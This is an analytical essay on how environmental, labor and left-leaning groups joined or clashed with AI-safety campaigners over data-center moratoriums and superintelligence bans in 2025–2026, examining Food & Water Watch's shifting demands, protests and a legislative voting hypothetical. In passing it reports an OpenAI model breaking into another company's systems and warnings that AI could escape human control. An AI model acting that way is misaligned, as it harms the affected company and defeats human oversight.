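On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which drew an unusually mixed group of signers. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been skeptical of AI doom. The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement criticizes Anthropic for warning against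 self-improving AI while racing to build it first. People can agree that a company's conduct contradicts its warnings but disagree about whether it should change its conduct or its warnings.

### How a water group came to warn of extinction

Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, is the best test of whether a campaign about water can become one about advanced AI. In October 2025 it called for a halt to all new large data centers, the same week that the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The two demands had almost nothing in common. Food & Water Watch's *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) bases its case for the halt on water, energy and utility costs. When the group's director, Wenonah Hauter, refers in it to an "existential threat", she means the strain on communities' water and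 power.

The group's main water figure was far too high. The group said that by 2028 data centers supporting AI could consume 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and 720 billion gallons of water "simply to cool the facilities". That is about 9 liters per kilowatt-hour, roughly 16 times the American average for cooling that Li and colleagues used, and more than twice what cooling and power plants consume together. The Lawrence Berkeley forecast implies only 34 to 68 billion gallons for cooling all the country's data centers in 2028. The group may have confused water withdrawal with water consumption, which can cause an error of about this size.

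Over the next few months, Food & Water Watch kept demanding a national data center moratorium and gave more reasons for it. Its *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a letter to Congress from more than 230 organizations, repeats the water figure, stated as the needs of 18.5 million households, and also cites climate change and lost jobs. In December 2025, the radio program CounterSpin interviewed Mitch Jones, who runs the group's policy and litigation work. The transcript was published as *Is It Worth Running a Race Where the Prize Is Some Dystopian Future* (Jackson, 2026).

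Food & Water Watch's longest statement of its case is *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (March 2026). It covers the risk of a stock market bubble, deepfakes, and chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. It also says that GPT-4 uses as much as three bottles of water to write a 100-word email. That is about what the discredited Washington Post estimate would give for a state that relies on dams. The introduction quotes Sam Altman's remark that AI will "most likely" lead to the end of the world, but only to explain why the public dislikes the industry. Elsewhere the paper calls AI "faulty technology". It asks for AI rules on jobs, copyright, privacy, children, deepfakes and democracy, among other issues, but doesn't mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

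In April, Jones was still asking only for a halt to data centers, in Food & Water Watch's *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to “Keep People First”* (2026). The group's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) describes an alliance it helped launch in June that also asked only for a halt, under the slogan "No New Data Centers!" By then, more than 500 health, faith, labor, environmental and community organizations had joined the call. The alliance's reasons were electricity bills, water, the climate and disruption to neighborhoods.

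In September, Food & Water Watch changed both its demand and its reasons. Its petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, asks Congress to pass the Sanders and Casar bill, which would also pause the development of advanced AI. The petition opens with a warning that "top AI scientists" see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. It mentions data centers only as something else the same executives have done wrong, and its case for the ban doesn't mention water use. Food & Water Watch was therefore already warning of extinction two months before *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) named the economy, democracy and the planet as what such AI threatens.

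Worry about water alone probably didn't lead the group there. An OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems in July. In September the heads of leading AI companies were warning about their own technology and calling for a pause. The petition quotes Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and another Anthropic researcher. Sanders may have mattered just as much. He had introduced the national moratorium the group wanted, and now had a second bill that needed supporters.

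The change also didn't require Food & Water Watch to give up its main belief. Months earlier, its policy director, Jim Walsh, had told Truthout that communities were recognizing how a few rich companies were "pushing risks and costs onto the public". Extinction is another risk that the companies impose on people who never agreed to it. This fits Sabatier's account if the group's core belief is about the companies' power and the list of harms is secondary.

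The case counts against part of Masley's argument. He expects the belief that AI does terrible harm to the environment to push people towards calling AI stupid, and in March the group did call it faulty. But six months later, the group was asking Congress to stop AI from disempowering humanity, and it still had not corrected its water figures.

The same history supports his argument about trustworthiness. The petition attributes the 10% figure to "top AI scientists", but the only scientist it cites for the figure is Anthropic's alignment science lead. Geoffrey Hinton and others have given similar estimates, so the claim isn't false, but the petition omits that the median researcher surveyed in 2023 said 5%. Anyone who wants to dismiss the warning can point out that it comes from people who overstated data centers' water use for cooling at least tenfold.

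The consumer group Public Citizen also kept an old demand but gave a new reason for it. Stancil (2023), in *Experts demand 'pause' to artificial intelligence until regulations are imposed*, reports that the group wanted a pause in April 2023 because of the harms of generative AI. In December 2025, Branch (2025) told a House committee on its behalf that those harms, including deepfakes, discrimination, workplace surveillance and fraud, were "no longer speculative". Eleven months later, Public Citizen and three other groups, including the child safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that their complaint describes the companies' products as ones "that could kill us all".

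In both cases, staff at national organizations changed their minds, or at least their message, but neither case shows that people who joined because they were worried about a well or a power bill did the same. According to Understanding AI, Paresh Dave of Wired has noticed that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition. If most local opponents wanted to stop AI, they would presumably object to these factories too, although the factories may face less opposition because they bring a town more jobs than data centers do.

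### Where alliances have strained

On February 28, 2026, Pause AI, whose members fear that AI could end humanity, marched through London with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Understanding AI quotes Phil Hazelden, a programmer who marched and shares Pause AI's fear, calling most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He disliked what he took for general left-wing hostility to big technology companies, and didn't feel that the other group was cooperating with him. This is one marcher's opinion, but it shows that allies who agree that AI is dangerous can still fall out over broader politics.

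The San Francisco protest three weeks later avoided the problem by asking for less. Michaël Trazzi, its main organizer, wanted each company to commit to a pause if all the others did. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he told Understanding AI. Several speakers talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, which they could do without adding to the demand. Trazzi had made the same request during a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office the previous September. Four months after the strike, a journalist asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause that every other company joined, and he answered "I think so."

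Elections strain alliances more than protests do, because supporters have to choose between candidates who differ on many issues. In North Carolina's March 2026 Democratic primary, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. A political committee led by Brad Carson, who campaigns for AI safeguards, backed Foushee, and she narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was running for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Voters and donors in these races also cared about many things besides AI, so the splits don't prove that the two camps disagree about it. But a safety group that wants Sanders' help with a bill may end up spending money against candidates he has endorsed.

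Disagreement about what AI can do has caused the most trouble in the labor movement. Many people in the movement see AI as the latest way to automate jobs and watch workers, and think AI companies exaggerate how fast it is improving. Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders' talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Sabatier's account would predict this conflict, since a union organizer who thinks AI is overhyped and a researcher who thinks it is improving alarmingly fast disagree about what the problem is.

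The warnings from AI executives in September 2026 divided the left in much the same way. On September 14, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, says that nobody can really trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe them about the danger. The next day, in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the real reason for talk of a slowdown could be how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money. They also asked why anyone should panic when existing laws would do.

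Greer's position shows that people can distrust the companies and still take the danger seriously. Some people on the left have changed their minds about AI without coming to trust the industry. One progressive writer in Common Dreams used to think AI was separate from other political struggles, but now argues that it gives more power to governments that spy on people and to companies that exploit workers. The writer wants "democratic control of advanced AI" to become a central progressive demand, and in the same passage mentions electricity, water and the risk from systems more capable than humans.

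### The other side organizes

AI companies form alliances too. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, reports that the new American Infrastructure Alliance will first try to stop states from blocking AI data centers. Its founders are a natural coalition in Yandle's sense, since a company that needs computers and investors who want to finance them can support the same rule without agreeing about anything else. Altman can therefore belong to the alliance while warning that AI might escape human control.

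Preventing states from blocking data centers may turn out to be a poor choice of first campaign. The attempt to stop states from passing AI laws did more than anything else to unite the industry's critics in 2025, and this campaign would again give rural Republicans, environmentalists and safety researchers something to oppose together. In its March paper, Food & Water Watch already demands an end to all efforts to override local control.

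The industry's defenders use mistakes about water to discredit opposition to data centers, but there is much less evidence that they use them to discredit warnings about catastrophe. When ITIF (2026) attacked the Sanders and Casar bill, it argued that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families, but it conceded that advanced AI "presents real questions". The executives who call the water claims false often warn about catastrophe themselves, so they would struggle to dismiss both concerns as the same panic. Conservative commentators are less tied to those warnings, and some already write about "environmental apocalypticism". They could easily link the water mistakes to the warnings about catastrophe now that an environmental group that has used a wrong water figure is campaigning against superintelligence.

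Each side tends to attribute the other's position to money or manipulation. Pro-AI groups blame China-linked accounts for resistance to data centers, a claim Food & Water Watch calls "laughable". Food & Water Watch, in turn, calls politicians who support the industry billionaires' "lackeys". Sabatier and his colleagues called this the "devil shift", in which political opponents come to see each other as more powerful and more malicious than they are. It helps hold a coalition together, because a frightening enemy makes allies' differences seem small, but it also makes compromise with the other side harder to accept.

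### What should follow a halt

A halt is a convenient demand for a mixed coalition because it postpones most disagreements. Trazzi's protest did not specify what a pause would involve in practice, which in Understanding AI's view helped attract more people. But allies who agree on a halt may want development to resume under very different conditions, or never.

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, which collected more than 120,000 signatures in just over a month, calls for a ban that would end if two conditions were met. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants its ban to be permanent.

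| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Food & Water Watch, March 2026 | New data centers | After rules fully protect people and the environment |
| AI Now Institute | New data centers | After public protections are in place |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | After broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
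| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Dangerous advances in AI's abilities | When development can go ahead without catastrophic risks |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Never |
| Sanders and Casar | Other advanced AI | After a new regulator has set rules and a review process |
| Stop AI | Smarter-than-human AI | Never |

Some of these proposals could conflict. The international agreement, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew up, would keep today's safe AI applications available. If more people used those applications, companies might need more data centers, which Food & Water Watch wants to prevent. In an op-ed, Jones (2026) writes that nobody has yet determined "if — not how" the industry can operate without harming people. A researcher who looks forward to safe AI curing diseases would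 be uneasy with an ally who doubts that any new data center is acceptable.

Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Thirty oppose data centers because of water use and power bills, 25 fear advanced AI, and 45 want to build the data centers. The first two groups vote to halt construction, 55 to 45. The builders then offer to use dry cooling and pay for their own power, and 20 of the 30 accept. The legislature ends the halt by 65 votes to 35, with no rules for advanced models. The builders could instead offer independent safety tests. If all 25 members who fear advanced AI accept, the halt ends by 70 votes to 30, with no protection for local water supplies or power bills.

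The builders would probably offer to settle over water first, since cooling equipment costs them money but safety tests could stop them from releasing a model. The 25 could protect themselves by getting their allies to promise, before the first vote, that neither group will settle without the other. Allies who distrust the companies on all of these risks would have more reason to keep that promise than allies who think AI is useless, who would have little reason to keep it once their own water was safe.
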